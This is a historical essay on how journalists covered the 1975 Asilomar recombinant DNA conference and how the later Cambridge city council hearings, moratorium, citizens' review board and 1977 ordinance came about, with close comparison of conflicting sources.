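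Rogers could also be rude. He described a scientist who hid his face from a photographer with a hat, like a newly arrested mafioso. Rogers did not name the man, but Cohen recognised himself and said in an oral history that the description "struck home". Cohen had been edgy that week and had not wanted to talk to the press. *Rolling Stone*'s readers probably learned more from this detail about how the scientists felt about being watched than they could have from any account of the sessions.

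Even so, Rogers mostly took the scientists' point of view. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Genetic Engineering* (2009), a sheet of readings for a bioethics class, presents his article as an account of scientists' efforts "to regulate themselves". The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), a review of *Biohazard*, observed that his articles examined the controversy from the perspective of the scientists involved. His main subject was therefore the strain of self-rule, and the main voices were those of the scientists attempting it. Watson kept a copy of the article, which is now among his papers at Cold Spring Harbor. It is in a file of correspondence with Rogers that runs into 1976, so the two men were evidently still in touch, whether or not Watson liked the article.

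Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, remarked in May 1975 that the organisers had written their official report "only to the cognoscenti in the field". Anyone else who wanted to know how the scientists had reached their decision had to rely on journalists. Rogers, who had the most space to explain it, published in the middle of June, when the interim rules had been in force at federally supported laboratories for nearly four months.

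### Respectful commentary or scare headlines

Two later accounts summed up the coverage in opposite ways, and neither gave an example. Fredrickson wrote that the reporters, once free to publish, released "generally laudatory, respectful commentary". Time, in its cover story of April 1977, wrote that newspapers "erupted with scare headlines" after Asilomar and alarmed the nation with exaggerated predictions of disaster.

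Fredrickson and Time may have had different stories in mind. Fredrickson was writing about the reporters who attended, while Time's complaint covered newspapers in general, most of which had nobody there. Reporters also rarely write their own headlines, so an editor far from Asilomar could have bought a sober article and given it a headline about a monster.

Fredrickson's verdict, though, fits the surviving coverage from the spring of 1975 much better. The sentence from the *Times* is even-handed, and the *Science News* headline is almost bureaucratic. The exceptions, Lederberg's complaint in the *Post* and Rogers's joke about the hat, are disrespectful but not alarming. The frightening headlines that historians quote, such as Perlman's "A Danger in Manmade Bacteria", date from July 1974, when the moratorium letter came out. *Time*'s writer claimed that newspapers paid little attention until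 Asilomar and panicked straight after it, and so seems to have misdated the alarm.

In the same passage, Time also says the conferees "readily" accepted what Berg's committee had drafted overnight, which is hard to reconcile with the shouting, the hurried amendments and the votes against. Fredrickson's list of reporters includes no one from Time. The magazine's complaint about headlines is also weakened by the title of its own article, *Doomsday*.

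The coverage did become more uneasy later in 1975. On 12 October *The Sun* of Baltimore ran an article headed "Bacterial experiments offer promise—and danger". On 29 November *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Stuart Auerbach, who had been at Asilomar, headed "Genetic engineering divides scientists". In December *Reader's Digest*, a monthly magazine that reached millions of homes where nobody read *Science*, published "Is science creating dangerous new bacteria?" That headline comes closest to what *Time* described, but it appeared ten months after the conference. *Time* was roughly right that the coverage grew more uneasy, but wrong about how quickly this happened.

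Respectful coverage also continued after the conference. In *The Genetic Engineers Still Await Guidelines*, published in *The New York Times* a year later, Tabitha Powledge (1976) called such an attempt at self-regulation "rare in the history of science". She wrote that the scientists had agreed, voluntarily and almost unanimously, to severe and cumbersome restrictions. She described both the fear of a cancer-causing microbe escaping and the hope of cheap insulin. She also objected that rules from NIH, which worked through its grants, would be hard to apply to industry or the military, where the need for regulation might be greatest. That criticism had little to do with how the conference was run.

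A year after the conference, Powledge was still drawing her experts from its guest list. In explaining what the technique might do, she named four scientists who had all been at Asilomar: Cohen, Lederberg, Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology and Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric. She also worked at the bioethics institute where Daniel Singer was vice president. There was nothing improper in this, and she was hardly uncritical.

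The evidence does not cover the papers that sent no reporter. Millions of Americans would have learned about Asilomar from a local daily or television, and a handful of national headlines is a poor guide to what they read or heard. Some of the papers that sent no one may well have run the scare headlines that Time later described. Finding out would mean going through those papers and counting, as later studies of the coverage have tried to do over longer periods.

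### What the reporters learned, and what they missed

The sixteen reporters came to know the subject unusually well over three and a half days of lectures. Baltimore had told the speakers not to simplify, so the reporters heard the uncertainties as the scientists described them to each other. The filing rule also helped by sparing them nightly deadlines. The best evidence that they followed the discussion is Rogers's work, which Fredrickson trusted enough to build on.

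Waiting also changed what counted as news. A story filed on Tuesday night would probably have begun with Watson's change of mind, and one filed on Wednesday with lawyers warning scientists about lawsuits. By Thursday afternoon the agreement was the obvious lead, and both events had become part of how it was reached. The few surviving examples fit this pattern. Science News headlined the decision in its 8 March issue, while Lederberg's objection appeared in a Sunday paper ten days after the vote and the fullest account of the quarrels did not appear until June. Publishing simultaneously may have strengthened the effect, because no reporter could get ahead of the others with an early story about a split, though with so few stories this is partly guesswork.

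The reporters may also have helped to produce the consensus they reported. Public scrutiny can make people more careful, but it can also make them reluctant to go home without a result. Dworkin listed public attention from the press among the pressures on the scientists to agree, along with the deadline, the expectations of the funding agencies and the wish to get back to work. He compared the conference to a New England town meeting of the seventeenth or eighteenth century, in which neighbours who lived close together badly wanted peace and ratified what their leaders proposed.

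While the newspapers waited, scientists were already spreading news of the research by phone. The main lodge had a single payphone, and Capron noticed a queue for it after every session. He eavesdropped and heard scientists telling colleagues at home about experiments they had just heard described and wanted to start as soon as they got back. In Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he said the meeting had been called because of dangers, "but the participants were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". A reporter could have opened a story with this scene to ask whether the scientists were the right people to judge the risks, but the account comes from Capron, half a century later.

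The most important thing the reporters missed was that Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique that Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before the conference and was furious, according to Cobb in Distillations, because the meeting would look like a way for scientists to get rich. Almost nobody else at Asilomar knew. On Wednesday evening Capron, who did not know about it, warned the scientists that "any appearance of self-serving" would lose them the public's goodwill.

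McElheny, one of the reporters in the chapel, had unwittingly helped bring about the patent, the biggest untold story of the week. He recalled in Xconomy that Niels Reimers, who ran technology licensing at Stanford, later told him that his front-page article of May 1974 had prompted Reimers to talk to Cohen about a patent.

Cobb thinks that if a journalist had written a savage article about the patent, the whole thing would have collapsed and the politicians would have stepped in. The filing rule would have held the article back until after the conference vote, but it could have appeared on the morning that NIH's advisers met to adopt the interim rules, which might have been worse. The reporters could hear everything said in the chapel, but nobody there mentioned the patent, which bore most closely on whether the scientists were disinterested. To find out about it, a reporter would have had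 to ask questions at Stanford.

The reporters also left some of their thoughts out of their stories. During one session, Perlman's recorder caught him asking, "Do you suppose all science policy gets made this way?" He said that the scientists could be precise in the laboratory but were no better than anybody else at making policy, and that he wouldn't put them down for it.

McElheny reached a similar view. He told Distillations that the young scientists watching the argument had gone ashen, and that the conference "was not some happy little parliament". In an interview in *Attempting the impossible at Asilomar*, he said he had not expected politicians to come down on the scientists "like a ton of bricks". This is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that he foresaw political interference as soon as the moratorium letter appeared. He was struck that "something almost impossible had been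 attempted" that week, because the scientists were trying to settle technical, political and social questions all at once. He said that every group of people is badly equipped to do that. On that view, a panel of ordinary citizens would have struggled too, at least if given only a week.

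## How the dispute reached Cambridge, 1975 to July 1976

Non-scientists took part in the dispute in the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, discussed recombinant DNA over two evenings. On 7 July the council voted five to four to ask the universities to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments for three months.

Reporting from Asilomar could have led to this vote, but the vote came sixteen months after the conference. The National Library of Medicine comes close to making that connection when it writes that the conference "had brought public attention" to the risks and that Cambridge and other cities then sought to regulate the research. It has the order of events right, but if stories about Asilomar had alarmed Cambridge, somebody there should have mentioned them, perhaps a councillor or a resident at the hearing. The conference could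 also have led to the vote through the rules that came out of it, whether or not anyone in Cambridge had read about it.

### The Senate and NIH

Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, reacted much sooner than anyone on the city council. His subcommittee held a hearing on genetic engineering on 22 April 1975, less than eight weeks after Asilomar. *Genetic engineering 1975* (Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee, 1975), the official record, gives the subject as the "relationship of free society and its scientific community", which suggests that Kennedy cared more about who governs science than about any particular microbe. Given the timing, Asilomar or news of it probably prompted the hearing.

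The hearing is harder to connect to Cambridge, even though Kennedy was the city's senator. In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a historian's study of MIT's archive on the dispute, Leber (2025) sees the influence running mainly from Cambridge to Washington. Kennedy did stay interested, and once NIH had its guidelines, he wrote that he was pleased the agency had involved "knowledgeable people from outside the medical research and scientific communities", and that his subcommittee would help to get all researchers to follow the guidelines.

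NIH had taken sixteen months to turn the interim rules into those guidelines. A draft circulated at Cold Spring Harbor in August 1975 drew sharp criticism from Science for the People and others, who thought it weaker than earlier versions. According to NIH, its advisory committee went through half a dozen working drafts and several open meetings before it recommended a text that December. In February 1976 the NIH director presented the text to a broader group of advisers, some of them from law and ethics, and heard public witnesses. This allowed more public participation than Asilomar had, although the witnesses had no vote.

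The critics still objected to the makeup of the drafting committee. Park and Thacher (1977) complained in *Dealing With Experts*, an article for Science for the People's magazine, that most of its members were already using recombinant DNA techniques or planning to.

The guidelines matched experiments to four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The lowest level required little beyond an ordinary laboratory. A P3 laboratory needed controlled access, a biohazard sign on the door and negative air pressure, and a P4 laboratory also needed airlocks and showers. A university that wanted to do P3 experiments would probably have to build something, which meant applying for money, holding committee meetings and deciding whether to tell the neighbours.

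The University of Michigan faced a dispute first, in early spring 1976, when Susan Wright, a historian of science on its faculty, and several colleagues challenged its plans for a recombinant DNA facility in Ann Arbor. The university held a two-day forum with speakers from across the country, and Park and Thacher put the attendance at over 600 throughout. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously. Two universities planned special laboratories at about the same time and both faced public disputes, which suggests that the building plans mattered more than the previous year's newspaper stories.

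### Two rooms at Harvard

Mark Ptashne, a molecular biologist, proposed that Harvard convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory. NIH provided $500,000. Researchers would put DNA from warm-blooded animals into *E. coli* to study how higher organisms control their genes.

Some of Ptashne's colleagues objected as soon as the biologists discussed the plan among themselves. The most prominent were Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, and her husband George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist. Hubbard doubted that containment would work, because people who handled *E. coli* would carry it out of the laboratory "on their clothes, in their hair, on their skin".

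The site made the dispute worse. Harvard meant to put the laboratory in its Biological Laboratories, which *Send In The Clones* (Chira, 1978) described as run-down and insect-infested. Wald said that the building was fifty years old and that he believed its ants could not be eradicated, and negative air pressure does not stop ants.

Hubbard and Wald did not depend on newspapers to learn about the bacterium or the building, and neither did Jonathan King of MIT, who had signed the open letter to Asilomar. King said in a July 1976 radio discussion, WGBH's *Pantechnicon; Dna*, that he and other Boston microbiologists had been opposing the research for two or three years. He said they had tried to arrange public forums and write newspaper articles, and other scientists had told them that the public would only get upset.

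King's recollections also suggest that the coverage of Asilomar had not stirred up interest around Boston. In the 2025 Distillations podcast *The People vs. Recombinant DNA*, he said that before the council hearings this was "kind of an abstract issue" and that he could not remember any reporter interviewing him about it. He was recalling events from nearly fifty years earlier, but a local critic with his record would probably remember if many reporters had called.

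A Harvard committee decided that spring that the research would be safe. *Junior Dr. Frankensteins?*, a comment in the Harvard Crimson the following year, recalled that most people at the university thought the matter would end there. Harvard did hold a meeting on the plan that outsiders could attend. Park and Thacher called it "low-key" and put the word "public" in quotation marks. Barbara Ackermann, a city councillor, attended. According to Distillations, she had watched *The Andromeda Strain* the night before. If any story had made her wary, it was probably this film, in which a microbe from space escapes inside a supposedly secure government laboratory.

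The laboratory eventually opened. Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race* that researchers started work there on Halloween night 1978, on the fourth floor of the Biological Laboratories. Distillations is therefore wrong to say that Harvard never built it. Leber claims only that nobody used it for P3 experiments, because NIH had relaxed its rules by then and Ptashne could work in an ordinary laboratory.

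### The *Boston Phoenix* and the mayor

On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, put the plan on its cover under the words "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD". The Harvard Crimson's retrospective *Testing ‘God’s Law’* quotes the article as warning that no Harvard official could guarantee the safety of the laboratory or the experiments, and that several were "convinced that some microorganisms will escape".

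The cover also advertised "dangers which the public knows little about". An editor had reason to print that line to sell papers, whether or not it was true. If it was true, the coverage of Asilomar had left little impression in greater Boston, even though readers there had been better informed than almost anywhere else because the *Globe* had sent Robert Cooke to the conference.

Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, read the article, according to Leber. Distillations reports that Ackermann brought him the news. Both may be true, and in either case he learned of the plan from a local source. He talked to Hubbard and Wald and then proposed a public hearing, which the council unanimously approved.

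Vellucci was in his early sixties, came from a working-class Italian American family and had been fighting Harvard for years, especially over its tax privileges. He had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. Barbara Culliton wrote in *Science* that recombinant DNA gave him an "ideal opportunity to go after Harvard" while protecting the innocent. Leber largely agrees, and adds that Vellucci probably wanted to please working-class voters and the councillors whose support he needed to remain mayor.

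Vellucci had better reasons too. King told Distillations that many of the mayor's relatives had worked in the biology laboratories, washing and sterilising glassware. Nobody had invited such workers to Asilomar. Vellucci may have both wanted to embarrass Harvard and worried about its laboratory workers, and probably nobody can now say which mattered more to him.

Vellucci sought out reporters before the hearing. When he announced it, he warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". He promised to keep an open mind and said in the same statement that he was against the project.

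A few weeks later he gave his own account on WGBH of how the controversy had begun. He said people were worried first of all because the matter had surfaced in the newspapers. He named the *Phoenix*, then the Boston dailies that followed it and *The Christian Science Monitor*, and then the scientists who had come forward, including Wald. He was sure the researchers would have carried on if the press had not exposed the issue. This is the best evidence that journalism caused the Cambridge dispute, and every story he mentioned seems to date from that June or later.

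Vellucci may have exaggerated, because a politician who has sought press attention has some reason to present himself as responding to public concern. But his order of events fits the dates. The first hearing took place fifteen days after the *Phoenix* article, and the *Monitor* was still covering the subject on the day of the second hearing, when Cowen (1976) wrote about "genetic tinkering" in *Danger*.

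### The hearing of 23 June

NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, the day of the first hearing. Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, took them to Cambridge and explained them to the council that evening.

People filled the council chamber and its gallery from seven o'clock until about midnight. Students from the city's public high school sang "This Land Is Your Land", and opponents held up signs reading "No Recombination without Representation". The country's bicentennial was eleven days away, and Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist, remembered a City Hall official dressed as the American flag. Television crews filmed the speakers and were free to broadcast the footage, which the rules at Asilomar would have forbidden, and no rule restricted when reporters could file their stories. McElheny called the meeting "a huge televised shouting match".

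Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, also recorded the five-hour hearing with his students, and about half an hour of the recording became a teaching film, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1978). He told Hubbard that the transcript by the city's stenographers was full of mistakes. The film is more reliable on what people said, but Leber points out that its editing concentrates on Vellucci's questions and the scientists' answers. People evidently wanted to read the transcripts, since the carbon copies ran out and the Science Museum Group's *Two volumes of transcripts from a hearing* (1976) records that photocopies replaced them.

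Vellucci began by telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations such as P3 and NIH. He said that most people in the room were laypeople and that the scientists would have to spell everything out. The councillors had only until midnight to get used to such language, compared with three and a half days for the reporters at Asilomar.

He then read out several questions. Had anyone thought to write to the mayor and council about these experiments? Did he have *E. coli* inside him at that moment? Could the scientists guarantee that there was no risk? Did scientists ever have accidents, or use poor judgment? Some of these were traps, because no honest scientist could promise zero risk. But the first was fair and awkward to answer, and the one about his own *E. coli* raised a central concern, since the choice of a bacterium that lives in people had alarmed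 Robert Pollack in 1971.

Ptashne replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked "just what the hell" Ptashne would do if he did produce one. Vellucci called out that they shouldn't put it in the sewer, and even Ptashne laughed. Ptashne then said the risks were smaller than those of crossing the street. Clem told him, correctly, that he had not answered the question, which was about how to respond to an accident rather than how likely one was.

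Clem asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military. When she said this was off the topic, he answered that it was the "fundamental issue". He argued that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. Singer also said she had been surprised to be counted among "those who are not concerned". She had been one of the more cautious scientists at Asilomar and was now defending the research against people who wanted to stop it.

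King and Hubbard spoke for the opposition. King said that the guidelines were like having the tobacco industry write the rules for tobacco safety. The open letter to Asilomar had made the same comparison sixteen months earlier and got little notice, but it had reached the participants on paper, and King was speaking in front of television cameras. He testified that people in his own department's laboratories got sick. He said that how to use a pipette was a scientific issue, but whether to go ahead with the research was not. The public paid for the research and bore the risk, he argued, so "let them decide".

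The critics disagreed about whether the hearings were fair. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) objected that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at both meetings. King belonged to the same organisation, yet on WGBH he praised the hearings as an adversary proceeding, more likely to bring out the truth than a process from which one side had excluded its critics. Vellucci said that the hearings had been open to anyone who telephoned. Even if Harvard drew up the list, its opponents spoke at length, which they had not done at Asilomar.

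Late in the evening Vellucci proposed that nobody in Cambridge do any recombinant DNA experiments for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment in his department, including many that no one had ever called dangerous. The council did not adopt the proposal. Distillations places it at the end of the second hearing, but it appears in Weiner's film, which MIT dates to June.

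### Berg's letter

Berg wrote to the mayor and council on 2 July, between the two hearings (Berg 1976). He introduced himself as a pioneer of the technique and "a leader amongst the scientists who first expressed concern" about its risks. He wrote that the risks were largely conjectural and that the new guidelines were stricter than any scientific evidence required. He added that physical and biological containment would back each other up. James Watson also sent a letter.

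Berg was asking for trust because he had given the warning himself, which is a reasonable kind of argument. If a man reports a gas leak in his own restaurant and closes it for the night, his neighbours have some reason to believe him the next day when he says the pipe is fixed, because he has shown that he will put their safety ahead of his takings.

The council still had to judge whether recombinant DNA research was safe, and some scientists, including some from Harvard, had just said that it was not. Berg responded mostly by attacking these critics. He accused those who called the benefits hypothetical and the risks real of "sophistry bordering on dishonesty" and warned of "self-appointed vigilante groups". He also advised the council to consider whom certain scientists spoke for, a question it could have asked about him too.

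King had already explained why reassurance might not work. According to GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), he told the 1976 hearings that someone who stands up in public and says there is no danger is "the last person that I am willing to trust". The remark does not quite fit Berg, who conceded some potential risk but spent much more of the letter on how small it was.

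The letter never mentions Asilomar. Berg relied on the guidelines, which the conference had helped to produce, and on his part in raising the alarm, but he did not tell the council that 150 scientists had debated the hazards for four days with reporters watching. If press access had earned the scientists any credit with the public, this was an obvious time to use it. He may have thought that citing the guidelines was enough. Or he may have realised that a council complaining that nobody had consulted it would not respond well to hearing about an invitation-only meeting in California.

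He ended more generously, proposing that the council join the scientists in monitoring compliance with the guidelines. The city would then have helped enforce the rules but not write them. The council voted five days later.

### Three months, six months or seven

The crowd at the second hearing, on 7 July, again overflowed the chamber, though McElheny remembered the hearing as calmer. The council voted five to four for what Science for the People called a three-month "good faith" moratorium, and decided to set up a board of residents to study the hazards. Clem told GBH News that handing the issue to a committee took it away from Vellucci and any other councillor who was grandstanding.

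The city's moratorium covered only experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Some later accounts, including one in the Crimson, describe a halt to all recombinant DNA research, but Science for the People, which wanted such a halt, complained that autumn that lower-risk work was continuing at both universities.

The moratorium was also a request, as Vellucci described it on WGBH. He said the universities had agreed to abide by it even if they didn't like it. He added that the city charter let five councillors declare an emergency, and that these could be the same five who had voted for the moratorium. So the universities complied voluntarily, but they had good reason to think the council might declare an emergency if they refused.

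Sources give the moratorium's length as three months, six months or longer. The council first set three months. Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that it then voted unanimously for three more, partly because the councillors wanted to see an environmental impact statement from NIH. Daniel Hayes of the residents' board said that his group had already agreed on the extension with the scientists and presented it to the council as a fait accompli. Leber, Park and Thacher and others most likely added the two periods together when they wrote of a six-month moratorium.

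That would have taken it to early January 1977, when the board was just delivering its report. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA* reported that Vellucci planned to propose another extension that month but held back because he had not seen the report. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* later put the total extension at four months, and The Economist's *One city's concern* counted seven months of delay up to the council's final vote on 7 February, exactly seven months after its first. The restriction therefore seems to have been set at three months, extended to six, and to have lasted about seven. The Crimson's claim in June 1977 that six months had stretched into nine doesn't fit the dates.

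Wald called the extension "very important but largely symbolic". Harvard had not yet built its P3 laboratory, so for much of the time that the city held up Ptashne's experiments, he had nowhere to do them.

### Who mentioned Asilomar?

In the parts of the hearings that Leber and Distillations quote, no councillor mentions Asilomar or any newspaper story about it. Some seem to have been hearing about recombinant DNA for the first time, and Hubbard recalled that a few could not pronounce it. Saundra Graham, a councillor, said she was "still wondering why this has been dropped in our laps" and supposed that there must be a great division among scientists. Sixteen months of coverage had apparently not prepared her for the question.

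Clem came closest to asking about scientific self-rule. He told the television series *Nova* that he soon realised he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the scientists had arrived at their rules. Much of that process had taken place at Asilomar. King attacked it too, saying that the people behind the guidelines were the ones doing the experiments, but he had objected to this before the conference ended and had not learned of it from the press.

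Residents who had heard of the 1974 moratorium may have taken it as an admission of guilt. Fifty years after the later pause in Cambridge, Bob Neer, who helped the city write its rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that people had taken the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire." Park and Thacher thought that news of the moratorium had spread well beyond scientists, and that disagreement among the experts had fed the public's doubts.

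Asilomar stories may have had some indirect influence. Someone at the *Phoenix* could have read one in 1975 and recognised a good subject when Harvard's plan came up. But local circumstances are enough to explain the dispute: a proposed laboratory in an ant-ridden building, biologists who publicly opposed it, a weekly paper that put it on the cover and a mayor who disliked Harvard.

The conference's rules probably mattered more than its publicity. The scientists at Asilomar had agreed to match precautions to danger, and NIH turned this into the P levels. Without those levels, Ptashne could have done his experiments in an ordinary laboratory, as Leber says he eventually did, and there would have been no meeting for Ackermann to attend. By labelling some experiments dangerous enough to need special rooms, the scientists gave their critics something definite to oppose and let the neighbours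 know where the work would be done.

On 6 August James Sullivan, the city manager, gave a simpler explanation in a letter to the council about the new board. The issue had come before the city, he wrote, "because of a dispute within the scientific community" (Sullivan 1976). He did not mention Asilomar or the newspapers. Because of the dispute, he had decided against a board of biologists, since he thought it would be extremely hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side.

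## The Cambridge citizens' board and the 1977 ordinance

Sullivan had also rejected a mixed board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also saw a problem in letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them, and Clem had made a similar argument in June. So he approached residents from different parts of the city, and nine agreed to serve on the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

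Francis Comunale, the city's commissioner of health and hospitals, chaired the board. His deputy was Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. John Brusch was a physician who specialised in infectious diseases, Constance Hughes a public health nurse and social worker, and William LeMessurier a structural engineer. Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun, was secretary to the directors of a local hospital. Cornelia Wheeler had sat on the city council, and Mary Nicoloro belonged to a neighbourhood citizens' committee. The ninth member was Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a programme in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University and later criticised the guest list at Asilomar.

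Later accounts put the membership at seven, eight or nine. Sullivan appointed nine people, but according to Park and Thacher, Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving eight voting members. Hayes then became chairman. Park and Thacher also mention equal numbers of men and women, which can only be true of the eight voting members. Cambridge Day's (2026) figure of seven is probably a mistake. Sullivan described Wheeler and Nicoloro by their public service, not their jobs. They may be the saleswoman and the homemaker on Park and Thacher's list, and Cambridge Day mentions a clerk from a typewriter ribbon company.

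None of the nine board members did biological research. They were hardly a random sample of Cambridge, since they included two doctors, a former mayor and a former councillor. Some were also already familiar with the dispute. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of recombinant DNA rules in Greater Boston, describes one member, Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People. Krimsky also became the board's best-known historian, and Leber notes that reviewers accused his book on the controversy of bias for that reason. Because he served on the board, his praise for it is not independent.

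### Seventy-five hours of testimony

Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge, but not whether anyone should engineer genes at all. The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans, call for reports from the universities' safety committees and take questions from residents.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony in just over four months. Park and Thacher write that it met "biweekly", which could mean every two weeks, but then each of the nine or so meetings would have had to last about eight hours. Cambridge Day reports two meetings a week, which would average about two hours each. The witnesses included NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, members of Science for the People and laboratory technicians.

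The members ran the inquiry rather like a jury, hearing and cross-examining both sides. According to Scheffler, they wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. This standard, which protects the accused in a criminal trial, here protected the residents by requiring the scientists to prove that the research was safe.

Krimsky's comments, which Park and Thacher printed, give some idea of how the members judged what they heard. He wrote that many assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Supporters of the research argued from analogy or drew predictions from evolutionary theory. A scientist might argue, for example, that a bacterium burdened with foreign genes would lose out to the ordinary bacteria in a person's gut. Even a sensible prediction like this has to be tested. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would hold in a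 working laboratory.

The members nevertheless supported the research, and Cambridge Day reports that they were united. It explains that the scientists in favour presented a more polished case and had the existing data behind them. Park and Thacher thought that the board could be critical largely because dissenting scientists and technicians could contradict the universities' experts. A citizens' board in a town without dissenters like Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King would have had much less basis for challenging those experts.

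### What the board added to the NIH guidelines

The board reported to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received the report on 5 January. The members recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra local safeguards. They said that the philosophical questions lay beyond their charge, but wrote that decisions about risk "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They believed the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks that informed citizens had not accepted.

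The Cambridge City Council wrote the recommendations into law in its 1977 *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*. The reasons in the right-hand column below are partly inferred from complaints people made before or during the inquiry.

| Local requirement | Risk or grievance behind it |
|---|---|
| A safety manual and compulsory training for all laboratory staff | Workers had complained of poor training |
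| Technicians and at least one outside resident on each institution's biohazards committee | Researchers were judging their own experiments |
| Specially weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment | Physical barriers might fail |
| Checks on the purity of the bacterial strain and on resistance to common antibiotics | A hardier strain might get in, or an infection might prove untreatable |
| Attempts to detect the bacteria in workers' intestines | Workers could carry *E. coli* home |
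| Investigation of unusual illnesses among workers, with a report to the city | An early infection might pass unnoticed |
| No rodents or insects where P2 or P3 work took place | Harvard's ants |
| A city biohazards committee to review proposals and visit laboratories | Nobody independent of the universities was checking locally |
| Fines of $200 a day and possible closure | NIH's main sanction was its grants |
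| No experiments that needed more than P3 and the weakened bacteria | Cambridge was densely populated |

The National Library of Medicine notes that the places for technicians and the compulsory training went beyond the NIH guidelines. Both addressed a grievance about laboratory working conditions that had little to do with exotic microbes. In the spring of 1976, members of Science for the People at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. Scheffler reports that the survey drew attention to untrained workers, missing occupational health services, and the lack of clean places to eat and of any system for enforcing safety rules.

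The main scientific disagreement was over the rule requiring bacteria weakened to the NIH grade EK2. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, thought the combination would be safe enough for P4 experiments. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, for the Harvard Crimson, that Meselson doubted any of the other 12 sites with NIH funding had to use EK2 in this way. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble. The board had borrowed the idea for the rule from a study at the University of Michigan.

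The ordinance also kept looser federal rules from taking effect automatically in Cambridge. If NIH lowered the containment level it had set for an experiment in June 1976, the city's committee had to approve the change before anyone in Cambridge could use the lower level.

The most important change may have been that the ordinance covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it, while the NIH guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money. The board also wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry. It proposed a national register of laboratory workers, because an illness that took years to appear would otherwise be very hard to trace to an experiment.

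### The vote of 7 February

The moratorium continued after the report. On 5 January Vellucci proposed another 90 days, and the council settled on 30. When Vellucci thanked the board, he said he hoped the Nobel committee would not overlook Cambridge.

On 7 February the council's ordinance committee passed 14 of 17 proposed amendments. Vellucci's amendment, which would have banned the research completely, failed. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed nine to none. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the mayor produced an affidavit explaining that he had voted yes only after losing, and asked the council to keep it on file. Vellucci also read a letter to Senator Kennedy calling for a congressional investigation and an end to NIH funding for the research.

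There was therefore less agreement than the unanimous vote suggests. It is unclear how close a proposal to ban P3 and P4 research indefinitely came to passing. Park and Thacher say it lost by six votes to five, but the council had only nine members.

Barbara Ackermann, who had steered the board's proposals through the council, gave a practical reason for rejecting a ban. If scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. She also expected other cities to take regulation more seriously than a ban.

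The fiercest argument was over money. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci wanted Harvard and MIT to pay between $11,000 and $24,000 a year for the city's biohazards committee. Another councillor, Francis Duehay, objected that an institution doing the research should not also finance its regulation.

### Frankenstein and the newspapers

Vellucci had made the hearings easy for reporters to cover. In May 1977 he told Rae Goodell, a communications scholar at MIT, that journalists "were never satisfied" unless he gave them a touch of Frankenstein, so he had played it "to the high heavens". Leber collects some of the resulting coverage. In June 1976 the *Boston Herald* reported that officials feared a laboratory "monster", and the *Real Paper*, a Boston weekly, announced that the city would investigate a "Frankenstein-Lab".

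The board's proceedings were less entertaining. Its members listened to witnesses for months and held some sessions in private. In October, while they were still at work, The Harvard Crimson's editorial *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) listed the research's hoped-for benefits, such as cheaper insulin, but still called it potentially dangerous. The student paper also published an appreciative article about Hayes when his board reported.

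More distant newspapers returned to the story for the result, often with Frankenstein imagery. The *Times* of London put "Frankenstein project given go-ahead in US" on its front page. A *Boston Globe* cartoon showed David Baltimore celebrating the council's decision among a crowd of laboratory creatures. *The Economist*, by contrast, found it striking that a city with a long feud against its universities had let the research continue. Leber picked his headlines to illustrate the Frankenstein theme, so they cannot show how common it was, only that it was still appearing in the papers after months of patient work by residents.

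Press reports differed even on the mood of the final meeting. The Economist described an angry debate. The Crimson ran its first report under the subheading "Stormy Session" but later that week called the meeting relatively calm.

### Who accepted the result

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said its members had educated themselves successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Meselson was also impressed, apart from his reservation about EK2. Wald's praise is the better evidence because the board had decided against him.

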